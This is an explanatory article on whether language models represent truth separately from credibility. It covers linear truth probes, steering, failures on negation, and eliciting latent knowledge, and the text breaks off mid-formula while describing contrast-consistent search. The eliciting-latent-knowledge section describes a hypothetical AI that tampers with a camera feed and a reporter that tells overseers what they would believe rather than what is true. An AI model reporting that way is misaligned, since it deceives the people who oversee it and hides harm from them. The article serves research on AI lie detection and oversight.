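# Separating internal representations of truth from representations of sounding credible in language models

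## What it means for a model to keep truth and credibility apart

Large language models learn to continue text, and a good deal of the text they learn from is false, some of it convincingly so. Researchers have shown that simple measurements of a model's internal state can often sort true statements from false ones. But true statements also tend to be familiar, likely and easy to believe, so a measurement may be responding to one of those properties rather than to truth. Researchers can test for this with sentences that are false but convincing, by checking whether anything inside the model marks such a sentence as false, separately from whatever marks it as believable.

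Whether a model keeps truth and credibility apart matters most to people who want to build lie detectors for AI systems, or who work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model represents internally when nobody can check the answer. A detector that measured believability instead of truth would catch obvious falsehoods but miss the convincing ones that people need it for.

### Reading a model's internal state

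A model first cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, transforms the list at every position, and adds its results to the existing lists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the running total as a shared channel called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original list plus everything the layers so far have written. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last layer and last token to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

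An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a list of weights of the same length, and a linear probe is little more than such a direction:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation, w the direction and b a constant. To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activation at the end of each statement, and choose w so that true statements score high and false ones low. One way to choose w is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. If true and false statements separate along w, then w is a truth direction. The probe's only input is the activation, not the sentence itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to working out from a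 brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and the idea is simpler than the name. Pick one true and one false statement at random. The AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the true one the higher score. Suppose a probe ranks five statements like this, with invented scores:

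| Statement | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway. | 0.94 | true |
| Nine is larger than seven. | 0.80 | true |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | 0.61 | false |
| The platypus lays eggs. | 0.55 | true |
| Penguins are fish. | 0.20 | false |

Three true and two false statements make six true-false pairs. The platypus statement ranks below the Sydney statement, but the other five pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value near 0 means the probe gets nearly every pair backwards, which takes as much information as getting them right.

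Researchers can also use the same direction in experiments called steering. They add a multiple of it to the activation while the model is running, h′ = h + αw, and observe the output. A model that had labelled a statement false may then label it true.

How to read the results also depends on whether the model is a base model or a chat model. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, produces a base model. Further training, much of it on human ratings of answers, turns this into a chat model, which replies as an assistant with a fairly steady character. A base model has no steady character whose view one could ask for, and it will continue a flat-earth pamphlet as readily as an encyclopaedia.

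### Six properties that usually travel together

The sentence "The Earth has seasons because its distance from the Sun changes" is false, because the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. This ground truth doesn't depend on what any model or reader believes.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the stance the ordinary assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. They check consistency by sampling five answers to each question. They also discard every question the assistant gets wrong, because they want to test for knowledge the model demonstrably has. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means default belief and ground truth never disagree in their data.

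The word "belief" is useful shorthand for a regularity in behaviour, at least in strong models, and need not imply an inner life. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 different prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as requests for a probability, a decision or a bet. They tested whether a single number inferred from some of a model's answers, read as a degree of belief, could predict the rest. For the most capable models, it ranked held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. It did much worse for weaker models.

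Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text given its context. Adding "A common mistake is to think that" before the sentence about the seasons raises that sentence's likelihood without changing whether it is true.

Stated confidence is how sure a speaker claims to be or sounds, not how often the speaker is right. The same claim can follow "It is well established that" or "I may be wrong, but". Persuasive wording covers the reasons, examples and appeals to authority given for a claim, such as "after all, you feel warmer when you stand closer to a fire". A speaker can sound confident without using persuasive wording, and vice versa.

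Finally, credibility depends on the reader as well as the statement. A ten-year-old may accept the account of the seasons at once, while an astronomer will reject it however well it is worded.

Accuracy and honesty can be measured separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models under pressure to make a false statement, then asked them neutral questions about the same fact to establish what they believed. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60), a decline that a test of accuracy alone would have missed.

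Truth is much harder to separate from common opinion. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that pretrained models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. If they encode nothing more than that, they would represent a misconception as true whenever it outnumbered its corrections in the data.

### Why the obvious examples are not enough

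Crossing truth with credibility gives four kinds of statement. Here is one of each, all about astronomy so that the topic stays fixed, with an ordinary adult as the reader:

| | Easy to believe | Hard to believe |
|---|---|---|
| True | The Moon goes round the Earth. | Venus takes longer to spin once on its axis than to go round the Sun. |
| False | The Earth has seasons because its distance from the Sun changes. | The Moon is larger than the Sun. |

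Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on statements like the one about the Moon's orbit and the one about the Moon's size. Every true statement in the training data is believable and every false one is absurd, so the truth labels are identical to credibility labels. Training on either set of labels gives the same w and b, and the data can't determine whether to call the result a truth probe or a credibility probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing.

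A probe that responds only to credibility would give 1 to every statement in the left-hand column and 0 to every statement in the right. Its AUROC for truth would be 1 on the believable truths and absurd falsehoods, but 0 on the other two cells, where it ranks the false claim about the seasons above the true one about Venus. If all four cells are the same size, the probe ranks a quarter of the true-false pairs correctly, ranks a quarter incorrectly and ties on the other half, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A probe that responded only to truth would have an AUROC of 1 in all three cases. Testing on only believable truths and absurd falsehoods can't distinguish the two probes, even with more data or a held-out set of the same kinds of statements.

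The statements in early datasets fell largely into those two cells. For *The Geometry of Truth*, an influential study of truth directions, Marks and Tegmark (2023) paired cities with wrong countries at random, producing statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", which few people who have heard of Baghdad would believe. They acknowledged that they made no attempt to separate true statements from widely believed ones, or from those that educated people believe. Datasets end up this way because researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, about facts the model has surely learned. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, such claims also tend to be easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners.

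Even a partial overlap can mislead a probe. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with a representation that did not contain the concept being probed for but did contain a second property. When the labels for the two were uncorrelated, the probe scored about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. Its accuracy rose as the correlation grew, although the representation still did not contain the concept.

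### Four tests of separation

Four tests can provide evidence that a model represents truth and credibility separately, and each requires more than a high score on a truth probe.

1. *The two labels disagree in the data.* Some truths must be hard to believe and some falsehoods easy. The same goes for the other properties: von Klinski and colleagues separate truth from likelihood by filling the context with wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, after which a false answer is the likelier continuation.
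2. *Each property can be decoded with the other held fixed.* In the table above, this means telling the Moon's orbit from the seasons within the left-hand column, and Venus from the Moon's size within the right. A probe for credibility must likewise work within each row. A pure credibility probe would score 0.5 for truth within either column.
3. *The directions differ.* The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random come out close to 0.
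4. *Changing one property leaves judgements of the other alone.* If steering along the credibility direction makes a model rate a sentence as more convincing, its verdict on whether the sentence is true should stay put.

If the truth and credibility labels agree throughout the data, the directions computed from them will coincide whatever the model does internally. A similarity score therefore means little until the data have passed the first test.

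Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, carried out most of this programme for a similar pair of properties, whether an argument is logically valid and whether its conclusion is "plausible", by which they mean factually true. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. "No dogs are cats, no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. They built 1,280 such arguments, half of them with true conclusions, so the labels for validity and plausibility often differ.

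Asked to judge validity without reasoning first, the chat model Qwen2.5-32B gave these percentages of correct answers:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid argument | 67.5 | 98.0 |

The model's accuracy was 39 points lower on valid arguments when the conclusion was false, and about 31 points lower on invalid arguments when the conclusion was true. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the average of these two gaps the content effect. Here it is 0.35, where 0 would mean that the truth of the conclusion has no influence on judgements of validity.

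Bertolazzi and colleagues found one direction that controlled a model's judgements of validity and another that controlled its judgements of truth. In the two models they examined most closely, the cosine similarity between these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, an angle of roughly 50 to 60 degrees. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks was between −0.17 and 0.13. In some of the later layers, steering along the truth direction flipped judgements of validity, and vice versa. By the last two tests, these models did not keep truth and validity apart.

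Some of the similarity between the two directions could come from how Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments. They used the model's own verdicts, which were swayed by whether the conclusions were true, so the group of "valid" arguments held too many true conclusions. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B dropped to 0.10 and the imbalance shrank with it, while the similarity showed no significant change across all the models tested. The similarity therefore looks real. It also seems that a model can have two closely aligned directions and still give nearly independent judgements, so the angle between them is not enough to predict how it will answer.

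Steering results also need careful interpretation. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two ways an intervention can fail. It can leave behind some of the information it was meant to remove, or it can damage correlated properties it was meant to spare. If steering for credibility changes a model's judgment of whether a statement is true, the model may use the same signal for credibility and truth, or the experimenter may have changed two separate signals at once.

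### Decoding a property does not show that the model uses it

A probe is trained separately, after the model is finished. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) therefore concludes that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that property in its predictions. Barez and colleagues add that an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

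Herrmann and Levinstein therefore make it a separate requirement for belief that the model uses the representation. In their example, an experimenter asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, then pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation to choose.

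Steering experiments often distinguish between probes with similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark trained two probes on the same city statements, one by logistic regression (a standard way to fit a classifier) and the other by subtracting averages. The two classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with very similar accuracy. They then steered the 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B along each probe's direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the other scored 0.77.

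Another result from the same experiment points the other way. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, with no truth labels, scored 0.70, even though probes trained on that text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets. The most likely explanation is that truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements used for steering. A strong steering effect therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not which property it represents.

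*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied one layer of the chat model Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many small components. The study ranked the components by how closely they lined up with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Removing 16 components that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27 per cent. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for components chosen at random. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18 per cent, so the direction did affect the answer, but in this layer most of the components that lined up best with the probe were not the ones that affected the answer most.

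*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a starker case in Minerva-7B. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77, yet intervening along its direction did not change the falsehood that the model went on to state. The model may not use this information, but its behaviour would also stay the same if it held a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn about removing information from a model.

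## Finding a truth direction from labelled statements

It is easy to find a direction that separates true from false statements in one labelled list. Since 2023, researchers have mostly argued about whether that direction also separates them in other lists, and why it sometimes classes true statements as false and false ones as true.

### From labelled sentences to a direction

Marks and Tegmark, whose datasets later studies still use, wrote their statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "[number] is larger than [number]". A template keeps grammar, topic and length nearly constant, so true and false statements differ in little besides truth. But many of the world's large cities are in China, so if wrong countries had been chosen evenly, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well using only the last word. Marks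 and Tegmark therefore drew each wrong country as often as it occurred in the true statements. When they joined two city statements with "and", they made each one true with probability 1/√2, independently of the other, so that about half of the joined statements were true.

The next choice is which token's activation to read. It should come late in the statement, because an activation contains no information about the words that follow it. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the activations, and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run. The copies that moved the model most towards "TRUE" came from the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the prompt, where the model was already forming its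 answer. The activations at the end of the statement seemed to represent a judgement on the whole statement, so they used the ones over the full stop at layer 15. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the same group appeared for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish vocabulary, so the full stop is a sensible default but isn't guaranteed to work.

With μ⁺ the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones, the difference-of-means direction and its probe are

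θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true) = σ(θ · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation after subtracting the overall average, and σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression uses the same σ but searches for the direction w that minimises the total penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions:

L(w) = −Σ [ yᵢ log σ(w · hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w · hᵢ)) ]

with yᵢ equal to 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

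Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data. Suppose activations have two dimensions. Truth adds (1, 0), falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated property adds (2, 2) when present and (−2, −2) when absent, equally often in both groups. The difference of means points along (1, 0), which matches the effect of truth, but it classifies badly because a true statement without the property sits at (−1, −2) and scores −1, as if it were false. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated property and gives every true statement +1 and every false one −1.

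The ranking reverses for steering. Turning a false activation into a true one takes a push of (2, 0). The push that makes the logistic probe classify it as true is (1, −1), which equals (2, 0) plus (−1, −1), so it also changes the unrelated property. Marks and Tegmark suspected this kind of interference, and in their steering experiments the difference of means outperformed the alternatives in seven of eight conditions. To classify new statements from the same source, they kept the difference-of-means direction θ but corrected the score to σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. This tilts the boundary roughly as logistic regression would.

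### What carried over to new topics

A probe that has learned only features of its training topic should fail on unrelated topics. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy, regardless of the method used to find the direction. Shared words or subject matter can hardly explain this transfer. Transfer was weaker in the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, where the comparisons clustered by surface features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, and the two lined up only in the 70B model. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties, and that truth is plausibly one of them.

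The obvious alternative explanation was that a truth probe detects how likely a statement is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages with no factual claim at issue, and ended each with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained on these passages can learn likelihood but not truth. It did well on Spanish vocabulary but scored worse than chance on some datasets, mainly those where the likelier statement tends to be false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the sentence false. Truth and log-probability correlated at −0.63 across the negated city statements and −0.89 across the negated Spanish ones.

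So the truth probes were not detecting likelihood alone. The steering results are more compatible with a partial contribution from likelihood. In the 70B model, steering with the difference-of-means direction for likelihood made the model treat false Spanish statements as true about as well as the truth directions did (0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 to 0.81 for the truth directions). It was far worse at making the model treat true statements as false, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.89 or more for the truth directions.

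### Probes that fail on "not"

Earlier in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had shown how much could go wrong. They rebuilt a set of probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed, which were small neural networks rather than single directions, and trained them on activations from LLaMA-30B. The statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Tested on a topic left out of training, the probes did respectably. Levinstein and Herrmann then took the scientific facts and inserted a negation, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These were the percentages correct:

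| Layer read | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The broader training behind the last column included the affirmative scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies, yet the probes still scored barely above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann inferred that the original probes had found some property that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

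They also doubted that better data could fully solve the problem, because separating truth from every property that overlaps with it, such as common belief, would require statements that nobody can label with certainty. Wrong labels may even favour a probe for one of those other properties. For example, the scientific facts included "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which is widely believed but not clearly true. If the dataset labels it true, a probe for common belief will score higher on it than a probe for truth.

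### Two components instead of one

Scoring 37 per cent on a two-way choice takes some information, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained where it comes from. They modelled the activation at the end of a statement as

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p, the polarity, is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separates true from false whatever the grammar. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but the other way round once the sentence contains "not".

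Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, with squared lengths 1 and 2. Among affirmative statements, the average true activation is μ + t_G + t_P and the average false one is μ − t_G − t_P, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along t_G + t_P. Its score for any statement, measured from μ, is

(t_G + t_P) · (τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P) = τ(1 + 2p)

This is 3τ for affirmative statements and −τ for negated ones:

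| Statement | τ | p | τ·p | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The probe's AUROC is 1 on the first pair and 0 on the second, even with noiseless, plentiful data. The order reverses because t_P is the longer of the two vectors. If it were shorter, the same probe would still sort negated statements correctly, but by a smaller margin.

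In these sentences the product τ·p is +1 exactly when the city and the country belong together, so the second component may have nothing to do with truth. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that models might represent a "close association" between, say, Beijing and China. Likelihood similarly rises with truth in affirmative statements and falls with it in negated ones. In the worked example, two thirds of the probe's score on affirmative statements comes from the second component.

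Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements fixes this. The t_P terms then cancel within each average, the difference of means becomes 2t_G, and the direction classifies all four sentences correctly. Adding negated statements about cities to the training set improved Marks and Tegmark's probes, mainly on other negated statements.

However, adding negations does not separate truth from credibility. "Paris is not in Japan" is true and easy to believe, while "Paris is not in France" is false and hard to believe. In every row of the table, what an ordinary reader would believe matches τ, so statements like these can't rule out that t_G is a direction for credibility.

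Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on this model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) describe its training algorithm in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. The algorithm fits a truth direction by least squares and then fits a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It projects each activation onto both directions and classifies the resulting pair of numbers. The second direction tracks p rather than the product τ·p, which in effect lets the threshold for "true" depend on whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The detector classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. Bürger and colleagues reported 93.8 per cent on 52 more realistic scenarios, in which the model itself produced lies after some preliminary context. An earlier version of the work reported 95 per cent on these scenarios, against 79 per cent for ordinary logistic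 regression.

This improved on earlier probes, which could fail when a statement contained the word "not". t_G may still be a mixture of several simpler features whose combination happens to track truth in the data so far. When a reader raised this possibility as an objection to *Truth is Universal*, Bürger agreed that he could not rule it out, but noted that the direction worked well on new topics, new sentence types and different final punctuation.

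### The balance shifts from layer to layer

In the two-part model, true and false affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the angle between them should be obtuse where t_P is longer, right where the lengths match, and acute where t_G is longer. Marks and Tegmark had seen this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for cities and negated cities began as opposites in earlier layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

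Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the shift in the chat model Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P. The probe results are consistent with this shift. A probe trained on plain city statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards, but its AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. In later layers it classified the negated statements well.

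Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. A near-perfect score at an early layer is weak evidence of what a probe has found, since at layer 7 the score came mostly from the component that reverses.

### Why next-word prediction might produce a truth signal

Pretraining does not reward a model for labelling sentences true or false, so the existence of a truth direction needs explaining. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel and colleagues, offers one explanation. They suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, working out whether the last statement was true helps a model predict the next one.

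Their toy world makes the benefit exact. Each training example contains two subjects and two attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first pair was correct can do no better than give the second correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that notices can be certain after a correct pair and spread its bets after a wrong one. When there are many possible attributes, the saving per prediction approaches

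H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This saving is one bit when half the examples are correct and only 0.08 of a bit when 99 per cent are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a truth signal to emerge when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer at ρ = 0.99. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute whether or not the first pair was correct. A linear probe began to separate correct from incorrect pairs only after about 7,500 batches, and the separation emerged abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in its memorised answer after an incorrect pair. When every training example was correct, the signal did not appear in the fully trained model.

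When the layer processes "capital of France", it adds the vector for "Paris" and subtracts the vector for "capital of France". When it processes "Paris", it adds the vector for "capital of France" and subtracts the vector for "Paris". These four contributions roughly cancel if the pair matches, but not if the text contains "Rome" instead of "Paris". If each contribution has length 1, the leftover has length 0 for a match and 2 for a mismatch. Transformers then rescale each activation to a standard length. After a match there is little leftover, so rescaling amplifies the prediction of the next attribute and the model becomes more confident. After a mismatch, the larger leftover outweighs that prediction. The rescaling also puts matched and mismatched pairs on opposite sides of a plane, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

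Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences, one type of fact at a time, went through the same two phases. The evidence from full-sized models is more indirect. In Llama 3 8B, putting two false sentences before a factual statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable. Steering towards the average true activation recovered some of the lost probability. These results would be expected if the model tracks the reliability of its context, but they do not show that it does so by subtraction.

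The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of news articles in which each event is labelled, and found that two events from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as a false event, so the clustering may reflect denials more than errors.

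If this account is right, the signal begins as a comparison between the text and the model's memory. The toy world has no negation, so the mechanism only detects whether subject and attribute match. In "Paris is not in France" they match, but the statement is false. The mechanism therefore looks more like an explanation of t_P than of t_G. A later step would have to combine the match with the "not", which would fit the order in which Poulis and colleagues found the two components.

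The toy model also leaves out popular misconceptions, the case that matters most for credibility. Its errors are random, so no wrong answer becomes popular. Real misconceptions recur, and the two parts of the theory then predict different results. Frequency would lead a language model to memorise the popular error as fact, but co-occurrence might let it learn that the error belongs with unreliable text. The toy experiments cannot show which effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on the misconception and on who repeats it.

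### Instructions, context and harder statements

Poulis and colleagues compared giving the model each statement alone with putting the question "Is the following correct?" before it. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, while directions found under differently worded questions were closely aligned. Changing the final punctuation did not explain the difference. Adding the question also helped some probes transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to statements about cities when the model read the statements alone, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included a request for a judgement. One possible explanation is that a model does more to check a claim when asked to.

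Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that a premise placed before a statement can also change a probe's output. They argue that it sometimes should. "In New York, days are shortest in December" is true, but after the premise that December is not in New York's winter, a model might reasonably treat it as false within that scenario. A probe that follows the premise is tracking what holds in the text, which may differ from ground truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones, and context generally widened the gap between true and false statements.

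Logical form is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions transferred well to simple logical transformations of statements. The directions transferred less well to the general-knowledge question sets MMLU and TriviaQA, and it was unclear whether the cause was unfamiliar subjects, ambiguous questions or difficulty.

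Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of statements while keeping the subject the same. All their factual statements drew on knowledge of where cities are, but some also required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on statements of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on the two-city version, which a model can solve by checking each city without really counting, reached only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Arithmetic showed a similar pattern, with probes trained on two operations scoring below 0.65 on three.

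These failures have different causes. For the five-city lists, a usable signal existed but the transferred probe missed it, so the direction had changed. For three-step arithmetic, there may have been little signal to find, because the wrong answers were within 10 of the right ones, and a small model that reads a sum once, without writing out steps, may never work out whether the answer is correct. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers. The four models they tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the boundary could lie elsewhere in larger models.

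Related work probes whether the model's own answer to a question is correct, rather than whether a statement it has read is true. The results there are worse. Azizian and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that directions from one task did not work on another, and that mixing tasks or combining probes did not fix this, probably because the activations for each task form a separate cluster. Ying and colleagues (2026) take the middle position that models encode truth at several levels of generality.

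### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of these probes choose between two labels. A probe with a single direction treats "less true" and "more false" as the same, so it must score even a sentence such as "The city of Velmora is in Tarquenia", where both names are invented. A score near the middle could reflect the model's uncertainty about a real fact or the absence of any fact. A score near either end would be worse, because it would mark the sentence as clearly true or clearly false.

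Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad classify statements as true, false or neither, instead of only true or false. They also use activations from across the statement, while most probes use only those from the last token. Because true and false have separate directions, a sentence can score low on both, which a single direction does not allow. This matters for separating truth from credibility because a sentence about an invented city can sound plausible. A two-class probe that labels it true may be responding to how ordinary it sounds, but the probe was also trained without a "neither" class.

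## Finding latent knowledge without trusted labels

A supervised truth probe needs correctly labelled statements. Claims about the capital of Australia are easy to label, but claims about a long program are much harder when the model that wrote it codes better than its reviewers. A probe trained on the reviewers' best guesses might learn to predict those guesses rather than the truth.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when trusted labels are unavailable. In their central example, what is true can differ from what a human observer would believe.

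### The translator and the simulator

In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor in the system takes the camera feed and a planned series of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good. Under some plans, the diamond would be stolen and the camera would show a fake picture of it. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere, but a person watching the video sees what looks like a safe diamond.

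One remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. People can supply reliable answers in simple cases, where they understand everything that happened, but Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that would both get those cases right. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

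| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the feed | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can't include successful fakes with correct labels, because the fakes would fool the people doing the labelling. On the remaining cases both reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't determine which one training will produce. If the data includes a few fakes with the wrong labels, the human simulator fits it better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

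It is hard to make training favor the direct translator over the human simulator. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the direct translator's answers also depend on events off camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations compatible with the video, and describe it. Its answers would vary a great deal without being any more informative about the diamond.

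In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and those mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training can still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training process doesn't favour one optimal agent over another.

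The theorem shows that the risk exists, but not how large it is. Real training favours some solutions over others, and translation might be simpler to learn than simulation. The theorem also applies only to feedback on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine activations. Another approach is to describe a better evaluator for the model to simulate. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used this approach to cut agreement with wrong one-digit sums from 47.9 to 21.6 per cent, although three of their nine training runs failed.

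### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for truth in a model's activations without using labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to one. CCS searches for a feature with this property, which Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have.

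The method starts from contrast pairs. Each yes-or-no question appears once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model reads both, and the researchers record an activation φ for each. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No":

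φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

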